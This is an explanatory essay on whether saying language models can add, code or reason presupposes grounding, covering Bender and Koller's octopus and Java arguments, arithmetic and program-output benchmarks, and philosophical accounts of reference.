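# Whether saying that language models can reason, code or do math presupposes grounding, and how to test such claims

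## What are language models, and what is claimed about their abilities?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Large language models are the core of the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and of the software agents that have changed programming since 2025. People routinely say these models can reason, code and do mathematics. Such statements, of the form "model M can do X", are capability claims, and their meaning is less obvious than it looks.

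Some philosophers and linguists hold that words like "reason" and "add" are justified only if the model's symbols connect to something outside text. On this view, a system trained only on text cannot really count, because it has only processed the word "two" alongside other words. Others think reliable success is enough, provided that neither recall nor luck explains it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière, 2024) traces the disagreement to much older debates about whether artificial neural networks can serve as models of the mind. Some of the older arguments concern a kind of system that few people now use, so this section first explains how language models work.

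### From next-token prediction to agents

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "14 plus 12 is", it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next in a real document, and computes a penalty, −log p. If that token was "26", the penalty, using natural logarithms, is about 0.69 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one that gave it 0.99. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer string.

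The penalty does not depend on how the model arrived at "26". A network that has stored the string "14 plus 12 is 26" does as well on that string as a network that has developed a procedure for adding. Telling the two networks apart requires testing them on sums that were missing from the training text.

A pure language model has only this training and no tools. For products in daily use, developers continue the training, first on examples of requests and good replies, so that the model answers a question instead of adding more questions to it. They then train it on human feedback. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that data workers or ordinary users judge the model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to adjust the weights.

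Models can also be trained on mathematics and programming problems by having a machine check their results. The model attempts a problem many times. A program runs the code or checks the answer, or a proof checker examines the proof, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This training on checked answers is a form of reinforcement learning. Unlike next-token prediction, it rewards an answer for being correct rather than for matching existing text. If the problem is 14 plus 12, the model is rewarded for "26" because that is the sum, whether or not anyone has ever written it down.

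Much of this training is done on models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2022 researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of a line of models that write such steps, called a reasoning trace, without being asked to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who says these are ordinary language models with more specific training and "no extra magic".

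Tools take current systems even further from the pure case. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is conventional code that builds prompts, calls outside programs, tracks the state of the work and feeds results back, in a loop that needs no human between steps. Suppose such an agent has to add two forty-digit numbers. The model writes a command for a calculator program, the harness runs the program and returns the sum, and the model copies the sum into its reply. Someone who says "it can add" is right about the whole system but may be wrong about the network inside it. Ordinary usage does little to distinguish the two. The textbook itself sometimes uses "LLM" (large language model) for language-only systems and sometimes for models that also process images, code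 and tool commands, though it flags the distinction where it matters.

An argument about what text prediction can or cannot produce is therefore about only one source of a system's abilities. It may still be a good argument, but it does not automatically apply to a network that developers have also trained against a proof checker, or to one that can use a calculator.

### Benchmarks

The usual evidence for a capability claim is a score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run the model on the items and report its accuracy, the share it gets right. The items may be bar exam questions, or problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Careful designers withhold some items from the model's developers, since a model trained on the answers may simply reproduce them. When François Chollet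 built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of 1,000 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, he published 800 and kept the other 200 private.

A benchmark score describes performance on particular items, so inferring a more general ability from it can be a mistake even when nobody has cheated. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system did very well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still do the task when the diagrams were removed. The wording of the questions happened to correlate with the right answers, so the benchmark hardly measured the ability to read diagrams.

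Mitchell also objects to inferring that AI can do a job because it can do some of the job's tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. She says that programs came to beat doctors on image benchmarks, but that ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, whose work is much more open-ended than a series of well-defined tasks.

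### What "the model can add" might mean

A person who says that a language model can add may mean only that it gives correct answers to addition problems. For example, it answers 26 when asked for 14 plus 12, and it gets nearly all of a thousand such questions right. Supporting this claim requires giving the model a list of sums and counting its correct answers.

The same words may instead mean that a model has a competence that transfers to problems that differ in relevant ways from those in its training. A model with this competence in arithmetic can solve sums it has not seen before, including sums with longer numbers, word problems, and sums in an unfamiliar notation. Someone who says this is predicting success on cases that nobody has tried, and a count of right answers on familiar sums is only weak evidence for that prediction.

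The speaker may instead mean that the model understands the sum, so that it grasps 14 and 12 as quantities and sees why putting them together makes 26. In the write-up of a 2025 lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell points out that many young children learn to recite the numbers and count before they know what the numbers mean as quantities. A pocket calculator is a stronger reason to keep the readings separate. It adds correctly, even with numbers nobody has typed into it before, yet few people would say that it understands addition.

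Mitchell's lecture also describes Clever Hans, a horse that people in Germany hailed in 1904 as the first thinking animal. When asked for 14 plus 12, Hans tapped a hoof 26 times. He could do this even when his trainer was away, and a commission found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been getting the right answers without doing arithmetic, by stopping when he saw small, involuntary signs of expectation in the questioner. Pfungst established this without a theory of understanding, by testing Hans under conditions in which an animal that could add would still succeed.

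Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what a person or system does on a given occasion. Either can be present without the other. A student who freezes in an exam may still have the competence, while one who has memorised a single worked problem can perform well on it but lacks the competence to solve it when its numbers change.

Understanding is harder to define. Mitchell recalls a philosopher who divided it into 25 types, and she doubts that any single notion is the real one. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) finds that the debate about machines mixes two definitions. It separates them with a thought experiment about a chatbot that outperforms people at every task but supposedly has no conscious experience. Readers who would say that the chatbot understands can look for evidence in increasingly hard tests, but no test score can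 satisfy those who would say it doesn't, because their question is about consciousness.

Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols or internal states and something outside language, such as the connection between the numeral "2" and pairs of things. The connection may run through cameras and instruments, for example, or through the people whose writing the model learned from. Someone who claims only that a model gives right answers doesn't need to discuss grounding, but someone who claims that it understands has to address it, because training determines what information about the world the model receives. Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues (2021) made this observation about training in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, when the best models still regularly lapsed into incoherence. They thought it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding,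 but they knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

### Agreement about outputs, disagreement about words

By late 2026, few people doubt what language models can produce. Agents have transformed software engineering, and models solve research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize. It states that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, even though it attacks the industry's conduct. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that models still need considerable supervision. He uses them to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. When an argument looks promising, he has two or three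 other models attack it, then reads it critically himself. Mitchell notes that a model can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it.

Bender reads such performances as the manipulation of linguistic form. She argues that readers understand a text by imagining a mind behind the words and asking what it was trying to convey, rather than by extracting a meaning contained in the words. In her view, they do the same by reflex with fluent text from a machine, even though there is no mind behind it. People did this in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot that did little more than turn users' statements back into questions. When researchers report that a model reasons, Bender's alternative hypothesis is that the system is modeling the distribution of word forms and the testers mistake this for reasoning. She also says that good evidence of reliability is lacking, and that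 a benchmark score cannot support a general capability claim without a theory of how the system produces its right answers. Her article is dated January 2026, some months before the first of the year's celebrated proofs. Those proofs have weakened her case on whether models produce right answers, but not her hypothesis about form, which does not depend on how many answers are right.

Mitchell is hard to place in either camp. When Quanta Magazine asked her what is known about AI reasoning, she began by saying that it works. But she worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons, in which case its success on one set of problems is a poor guide to how it will do on the next. This is a doubt about competence, which more experiments could settle either way.

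In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), Andy Masley argues that models literally think and understand. He does not claim that they have experiences, and he argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. People say that a forklift lifts and a laptop computes, though lifting was once something only animals did and "computer" was once a job title. Masley thinks human vocabulary can mislead people by suggesting abilities a machine lacks, but that refusing to use it can also hide abilities the machine has. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever take a bolder position, the "Whole Hog Thesis", which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses. They hold that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, with beliefs and desires of its own.

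Bender and Masley could watch the same model add the same thousand numbers, agree on every mark, and still disagree about more than a word. People who deny that a model can think, Masley says, usually go on to infer that it will fail when it has to extend a line of reasoning to a case it has not seen. It is just as easy to infer an ability from the word "understand". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND", because the name assumes what the programmer ought to show. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anybody. Both inferences move from a word about understanding to a prediction about transfer, and the prediction, at least, can be tested. But it is hard to find an unseen case. When Mitchell was asked in July 2026 whether machines could now carry their brilliance from one domain to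 another, she answered that she did not know how to talk about transfer when a model has been trained on everything, least of all in mathematics.

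## Why was text alone thought too little for arithmetic and code, and what happened?

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. In an appendix, they inferred that no pure language model would manage a sum as simple as three plus five, which was specific enough to check. This prediction was wrong. Bender and others still defend the argument about meaning, and whether the failed prediction refutes it depends on how the two are connected.

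### The room and the dictionary

The argument has two well-known predecessors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters in the rule book, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply and passes them back. The rules work so well that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle held that the person still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too handles symbols only by their shapes. He assumed from the start that the machine behaves perfectly, so no test result could count against his argument.

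In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into a question about learning. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He answered that some words must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, through the ability to pick out things with the senses, and that other words can then be defined using those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. Harnad's argument leaves open how many words must be grounded in the senses, which matters a good deal for a learner that has read most of the web.

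### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever is observable in language itself, such as marks on a page or characters in a file. Meaning is a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) that link an expression e to the communicative intent i it is used to convey, and that intent concerns something outside language. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the host to shut the window, and the host understands the remark by inferring that wish from the words. The conventional meaning of an expression, which stays the same whenever people use it, helps the host infer the wish but does not determine it. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a pure language model, one trained only on form.

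Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages in English through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it listens for a long time and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts B off and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O may get by with the kind of praise B used to send, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller expect O to have nothing useful to offer, since it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

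This is a bolder position than Searle's. Julian Michael, a researcher in language technology, points out the difference in the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Searle's machine passes every test and still doesn't understand, whereas Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would eventually fail a sensitive enough test because of what its training lacked.

A second thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java. A developer trains a model, of any kind and for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets only the code, without a compiler or any program's inputs or outputs. The developer then asks it to execute a program and give the output. Here M is exactly defined, because it pairs each program with a function from inputs to outputs. For example, the meaning of a program that reads a number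 and prints its double is the function that takes 3 to 6 and 10 to 20. A model could learn from the code that an asterisk often stands between a name and a number, but Bender and Koller thought it could not learn that the asterisk multiplies. They therefore considered the task plainly impossible.

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language: a communicative intent for an utterance, a function from inputs to outputs for a program.
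2. The training data of a pure language model contain only expressions.
3. A learner cannot acquire a relation from data that show only one side of it.
4. So a pure language model cannot learn meaning.
5. Some tasks require a grasp of meaning, even when the answer consists only of text.
6. So a pure language model will fail some sufficiently sensitive test.

Step 4 is the conclusion about meaning. Getting from there to a prediction about behaviour requires premise 5, which Searle, for one, would have rejected. Step 6 is also weaker than it sounds, because it implies only that a failing test exists, not which test it is. According to Michael, Bender said in the conference's online chat that the octopus was meant to show what is missing from such a system's input, and that the exact circumstances in which O could fool A were beside the point.

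### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller made a more definite claim in the appendices. They gave GPT-2, a pure language model released by OpenAI in 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue the text five times. It got the sum wrong or did not answer it. They explained that solving such a problem requires a reader to interpret language into an external world, here the world of arithmetic. They concluded that this was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

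Michael objected that the experiment was a poor measure of ability. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a page that opens with "Three plus five equals" could be a joke or a riddle as easily as a lesson. He compares it with BERT, an earlier model that fills in blanks. Given "A robin is not a ___", BERT ranked "robin" first and "bird" second. Predicting what people tend to write after those words is different from judging what would make the sentence true, so these answers don't necessarily show a failure to grasp negation. Similarly, a model might be able to add but not do so, because the prompt gave no sign that the answer should be correct.

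*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) had already described GPT-3, OpenAI's pure language model with 175 billion weights, when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several prompts from Bender and Koller's appendix on GPT-3 and, according to Michael, it got the arithmetic right. The scores in the table, taken from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), show how far the ability reached and how much it depended on having solved examples in the prompt.

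| Task for GPT-3 | No examples in the prompt | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

The right-hand column supports Michael's objection, since GPT-3 went from 34% to 80% on three-digit sums, with the same weights, once the prompt made the task clear. But its accuracy also fell from 100% on two-digit sums to 9% on five-digit sums, which would not happen to someone who had mastered column addition. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that the accuracy of models in this period closely followed how often the numbers in a problem occurred in ordinary text. GPT-3 could handle a long sum if people often wrote it down, such as 12345678 + 87654321. A critic could fairly say that GPT-3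 had memorized a lot of arithmetic and only partly learned how to do it.

Part of the trouble was how the models split numbers into tokens. A model with a fixed vocabulary cuts a long number at unpredictable places, so the digits that a person would line up in columns may end up inside different tokens. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) tested this by further training GPT-2, the model that had failed at three plus five, on arithmetic problems in which every number was broken into its digits. The resulting model, Calculon, did very well on numbers it had not seen, including the four-digit and five-digit problems that GPT-3 had failed. It learned addition and subtraction better than multiplication. Giving GPT-3 the digit format in its prompt, without further training, produced worse results than OpenAI's original test.

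Calculon had special training in arithmetic, so its results don't rule out the objection that ordinary text would never have been enough. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) largely answers that objection. It tested four models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families that had no instruction training or fine-tuning on arithmetic. Each prompt contained one solved problem and one to complete. On three-digit addition and subtraction without carrying, the models scored between 98.5% and 100%.

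There are 108,900 ways to add two three-digit numbers to a three-digit total without carrying. A model's training text could in principle contain many of them, but a table of 55 one-digit sums, applied column by column, gives all the answers. Baeumel and colleagues found signs that models do work column by column. They located groups of units inside the network that respond to particular columns, and copied the activity of one group from one sum into another. For example, when the model is adding 347 + 231, which is 578, they copy in the units-column activity from 261 + 512, which ends in 3, and the model answers 573. In the smaller Llama model, such swaps produced the expected answer in 51% of cases for the units column, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The columns are therefore not perfectly separate, but if the model only stored whole sums, these swaps would not change one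 digit and leave the others intact.

### Text that contains its own answers

Arithmetic was a poor example for Bender and Koller to choose, because ordinary text is full of solved problems. The sentence "three plus five is eight", a price list with a total, and a page of homework answers all show a learner both an input and its output. According to Premise 3, data that shows only one side of a relation cannot teach the relation, but written arithmetic shows both sides as strings.

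Bender and Koller addressed the same point when colleagues raised it about Java. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether another program does what it should. A test may assert that a function called `double` returns 6 when given 3, which is one of the input-output pairs that make up the function's meaning. They conceded that a learner could conceivably acquire the meaning of Java from such pairs. But they held that its human developer would first have to enable it to identify and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

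Michael answers that nobody needs to equip the learner with anything extra. Java programmers often write tests with a command called `assertEquals`, which takes two values and reports an error if they differ. Suppose a model has to predict what comes after `assertEquals(double(3), `. The most likely continuation is 6, and the way to predict it reliably is to work out what the function does, so evaluating programs becomes part of predicting text. He also mentions weaker clues, such as the fact that when programmers use a number to pick an item from a list, the number nearly always falls within the list's length. Such regularities limit what the arithmetic in the code can be doing.

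However, as Michael also notes, programmers do not choose their tests at random. If they favour small round numbers, or cases in which the function behaves simply, a model may learn the habits of test writers instead of the rules of Java. It would then make mistakes on unusual programs despite doing well on typical ones.

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith formalized the question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Their learner gets much more help than any real one. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always receives a true answer, as though it had access to every correct assertion a programmer could write. But it never sees the values themselves. Merrill and colleagues ask whether this learner can emulate the meaning of the language. To do so, it must compute representations of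 expressions that suffice to tell which ones have the same value.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can give two expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same value. To represent an expression e, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals e. The first match becomes the representation. The search always ends because e itself is on the list. If the first match for "3+5" is "8", then "2+6" is also represented by "8", while "3+6" gets a different representation.

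Programming languages with variables do not satisfy that condition. The expression "x+5" equals 8 in a program that has set x to 3, but it can have a different value in another program. Merrill and colleagues proved that when values depend on context in this way, there are classes of languages that no procedure can emulate. Two expressions may agree in every context the learner has asked about but differ in one it has not. Because there are infinitely many contexts, no finite number of questions can rule this out.

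The first result shows that premise 3 is too simple, because a learner that sees only strings can recover exactly which expressions share a value. The second supports Bender and Koller's suspicion that assertions do not fully determine meaning. But it concerns exact emulation in the worst case, so it does not imply that a model trained on real code will get any particular share of real programs wrong. Even where emulation succeeds, the learner's "8" is just another string. The learner is like a student of Harnad's dictionary who has a perfect list of synonyms. Someone who accepts premise 1 can say that this student knows which words have the same meaning but not what any of them means.

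### Predicting what a program prints

In the Java thought experiment, a model has to say what a program will output. Researchers have since made that a standard test, mostly with Python. For *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many short functions, ran them to get the correct outputs, and removed any that needed hard arithmetic or a long memory. They kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines, which they thought a good programmer could work through in about a minute. In one task, the model is given a function and an input and has to give the output. In the other, it is given the function and an output and has to find an input that would produce it.

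One of the functions removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e" from the end of what is left. Given "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing because the string ends in "e". The second step removes both e's, so the answer is "xxxxaa". GPT-4, then the strongest model in the test, answered "xxxx". It had apparently removed all the letters the function mentions, ignoring the order of the steps. GPT-4 gave the right output for 63% of the functions when it answered at once and 81% when it wrote out its steps first. The best models with publicly available weights, which had been trained on enormous amounts of code, reached 44% without written steps.

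Gu and colleagues also found that a model can get better at writing code without getting better at predicting what code does. WizardCoder was a version of Meta's model Code Llama with further training on material derived from OpenAI's models. The extra training raised its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs from descriptions, from 53.7% to 73.2%, but it was no better than Code Llama at predicting outputs. Among models not trained on such material, those that scored higher on one task tended to score higher on the other.

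The models closest to the one Bender and Koller imagined are those trained mainly on public source code. One of the models in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) improved drastically on its predecessor in both CRUXEval tasks. But none of these models meets the conditions of the thought experiment, because their training data includes unit tests, comments and explanations in English. The names used in code also give clues to what it does. Gu and colleagues note that Merrill and colleagues' negative result assumes that syntax is independent of semantics, whereas a Python programmer who wants to count something usually calls a function named `count`.

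Meta's Code World Model comes closer to showing what code alone leaves out. Its developers trained it on traces of Python programs, which record how the variables change as a program runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between small versions of the model trained with and without these traces. The traces raised accuracy at predicting program outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. This gain suggests that Bender and Koller had identified something important when they said that code without its execution lacks the information needed to execute it. But the version without the traces was already right almost half the time. The traces also made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software from actual bug reports. The scores were 18.6% without the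 traces and 18.4% with them.

Chen and colleagues then built a much harder test than CRUXEval. It uses 371 programs, most of them solutions to difficult programming contest problems, and has 400 cases with four questions each. Two questions are about what the program prints, one for an input that takes few steps and one for an input that takes more. The other two are about the values of certain variables in the longer run, one partway through a loop and one just after it. In one case, the short input has five characters and the long input has 1,002, and the program prints 251502 for the long one. The models had no tools and could not run the code.

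| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

A model that predicts the output of 77% of these programs on the longer inputs is doing what the Java example was supposed to rule out, though it is very different from the model in that example. The strongest results all come when models reason before they answer, and much of that skill comes from training on checked answers. Models still fail on some programs. Chen and colleagues included a routine for routing flows through a network, taken from a widely used software library, and the best model answered only 6 of 120 questions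 about it correctly. Few programmers could trace such a run in their heads either. The drop in accuracy from shorter to longer runs is hard to attribute to length alone, because a longer input also changes which branches the program takes and how large its numbers get.

Other researchers doubt that a correct output shows that a model has followed the program. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected several differently written programs for each of 60 problems and asked eight models about the programs' outputs and intermediate values. When GPT-5 answered directly, it predicted every output of every version for 85% of the problems, but it answered only 19% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. Gao and colleagues call this superficial execution. That label may be too harsh, because the value of a variable in the middle of a nested loop can be harder to work out than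 the final result, and GPT-5's score on those questions rose to 65% with written steps. Models also generally did best on programs written by models from their own family, which fits Bender's view better, since style should make no difference to a system that simply carries out the instructions.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tries more directly to separate the rules of a language from familiarity with it. The researchers gave open-weight coding models a formal definition of what each construct in a small programming language does, and asked whether a given program would run or stop with an error. In some versions they swapped the meanings of familiar keywords or replaced the keywords with obscure ones. Accuracy fell sharply, and the researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on patterns from their training. The models had learned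 what the keywords ordinarily do, which is more than the Java argument allowed, but they had trouble setting it aside. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that CRUXEval overstates models' ability because its functions are so short, and uses real-world programs instead.

### What the results refute and what they leave alone

The claim that any pure language model would fail at "Three plus five equals" is false. A defender could correctly say that GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not pure, but GPT-3, as OpenAI first described it, and the models that Baeumel and colleagues tested all learned arithmetic by predicting text. A defender could also say that sums written out in a training text provide partial grounding, as Bender and Koller said of unit tests. But GPT-2's training text also contained plenty of written sums, so GPT-2 would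 have been partly grounded too, and its failure could not have been evidence of what happens to models without grounding.

When a prediction fails, at least one premise behind it is false, but the failure does not show which. Here it could be premise 3, since text with enough worked sums may reveal the relation between numerals and numbers, at least up to the choice of labels. It could also be the assumption that arithmetic requires a grasp of meaning. Bender and Koller can easily drop that assumption, as the example of the pocket calculator shows, and keep their full conclusion about meaning. But they would then need a way to say in advance which tasks do require meaning. Without one, their argument gives no reason to expect failure at addition, programming or any other particular task.

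The experiments above don't refute the strict claim about Java, because none of them used a model trained under its conditions. A fair test would require training a model on a large body of code without assertions, recorded outputs or explanatory comments, and probably with the descriptive names replaced too. Such a model might well be unable to execute anything. But the strict claim doesn't apply to the coding models that people use, because their training text contains all of these things. The experiments do contradict the broader lesson that many readers drew from the example, that a system which learns to program from text will not be able to work out what programs do.

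The octopus case is harder to judge, because a system can pass any number of tests and still fail a more sensitive one (step 6). OpenAI came close to a small version of the octopus test when it asked people to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while they spotted the output of a deliberately bad model 86% of the time. Bender fairly replied that human capabilities extend far beyond writing journalistic prose. Branwen, with some effort, also got GPT-3 to produce reasonable advice about the bear. But GPT-3's training text almost certainly contained advice on handling wildlife, and Bender and Koller had wanted a response to an unprecedented situation.

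Michael worries about where such replies lead. He recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about pronouns meant to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She said it would mean the challenge wasn't the test they had thought it was. She turned out to be right, since researchers later found shortcuts in the questions. But a person who gives that answer every time can't learn anything from tests.

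Michael also questions how much grounding a learner needs. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of those scales are. It then comes ashore, and A shows it one example of each extreme. It can now correctly apply "lavender" to things it sees. Michael thinks it learned the word's meaning partly underwater and partly on land. Bender accepted in the chat that a "toe hold" outside language, combined with the structure of language, could in principle take a system a long way. If so, premise 3 still holds for the toehold, but the text contained most of what the octopus needed.

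The scores don't affect step 4, the conclusion about meaning, because it follows from a definition of meaning and a description of the training data. They don't affect the phrase "stochastic parrot", which made the argument famous, either. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In a May 2026 post, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. That is consistent with her part in the original argument, which called the impossibility a priori, and it answers critics who present each new success as a refutation of the phrase. It is a weaker answer about the appendix, where she and Koller did make an empirical claim. And if no success can count against the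 description, it gives no reason to predict failure either, so anyone who says a language model cannot add because it is a stochastic parrot needs further evidence about addition.

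## In what senses can a language model be grounded?

Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that had contact only with the messages it intercepted, and concluded that it could not learn what the words meant. Researchers disagree about whether this settles the matter for language models. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language technology, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. They disagree partly because people use "grounding" for several different connections, and a model can have one without the others.

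### Five kinds of grounding

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) separate five of these connections in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Their title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. They ask whether such vectors, and the sentences a model computes from them, have meaning that does not depend on anyone's interpretation (intrinsic meaning). If ants happen to leave tracks that spell "dog", a passer-by can read them, but the tracks themselves are not about dogs.

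| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with the word "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word picks out actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or from movement | A mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" goes with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | Two people make sure they mean the same thing by "dog" |
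| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A program looks up facts about dogs in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, but a mental image of a dog is also a representation, and something has to make it an image of dogs. If it is an image of dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance provides the connection to the world, rather than the link between word and image. Connecting words to a database leaves the same problem. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by searching stored medical rules, but those rules were made of symbols whose meaning also needed explaining. Two speakers can align their use of a word only if their words and thoughts already have content. Relations between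 words lead only to more words, as in Harnad's dictionary, but logical words are an exception. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it allows, in which case a model could learn all of it from text.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that bears on the problem, but considers the problem unsolved. The argument by elimination shows only that the other kinds cannot make the first connection between a representation and the world. It leaves open whether a system needs them to do anything useful with that connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that they are not asking whether models understand.

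### How a word reaches what it refers to

A speaker may need to know very little about something to refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. His beliefs therefore cannot be what connects the name to Peano. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech, because "beech" refers to whatever tree experts use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen take this view,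 called externalism, from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

A model trained on Luke's sentence receives a string with the same history. The string alone does not reveal that history, but this does not matter, because Luke cannot inspect it either. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to the community of speakers who use the name, and they leave open whether it does. A critic might object that membership requires intending to use words as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can be very slight, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community. They admit, however, that models are a much harder case than Luke or the ants.

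To show that reference does not depend on the senses, they describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages directly from his brain. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he has joined the community and that his words refer. The example is convincing about the senses but less convincing about language models, because readers readily assume that Izzy, as a human, wants to get out, and they may not assume that a model has such wants.

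Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their claim is quite limited. It is about whether a model's words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The word "Peano" in a model's output could refer to Peano even if everything the model wrote about him were false.

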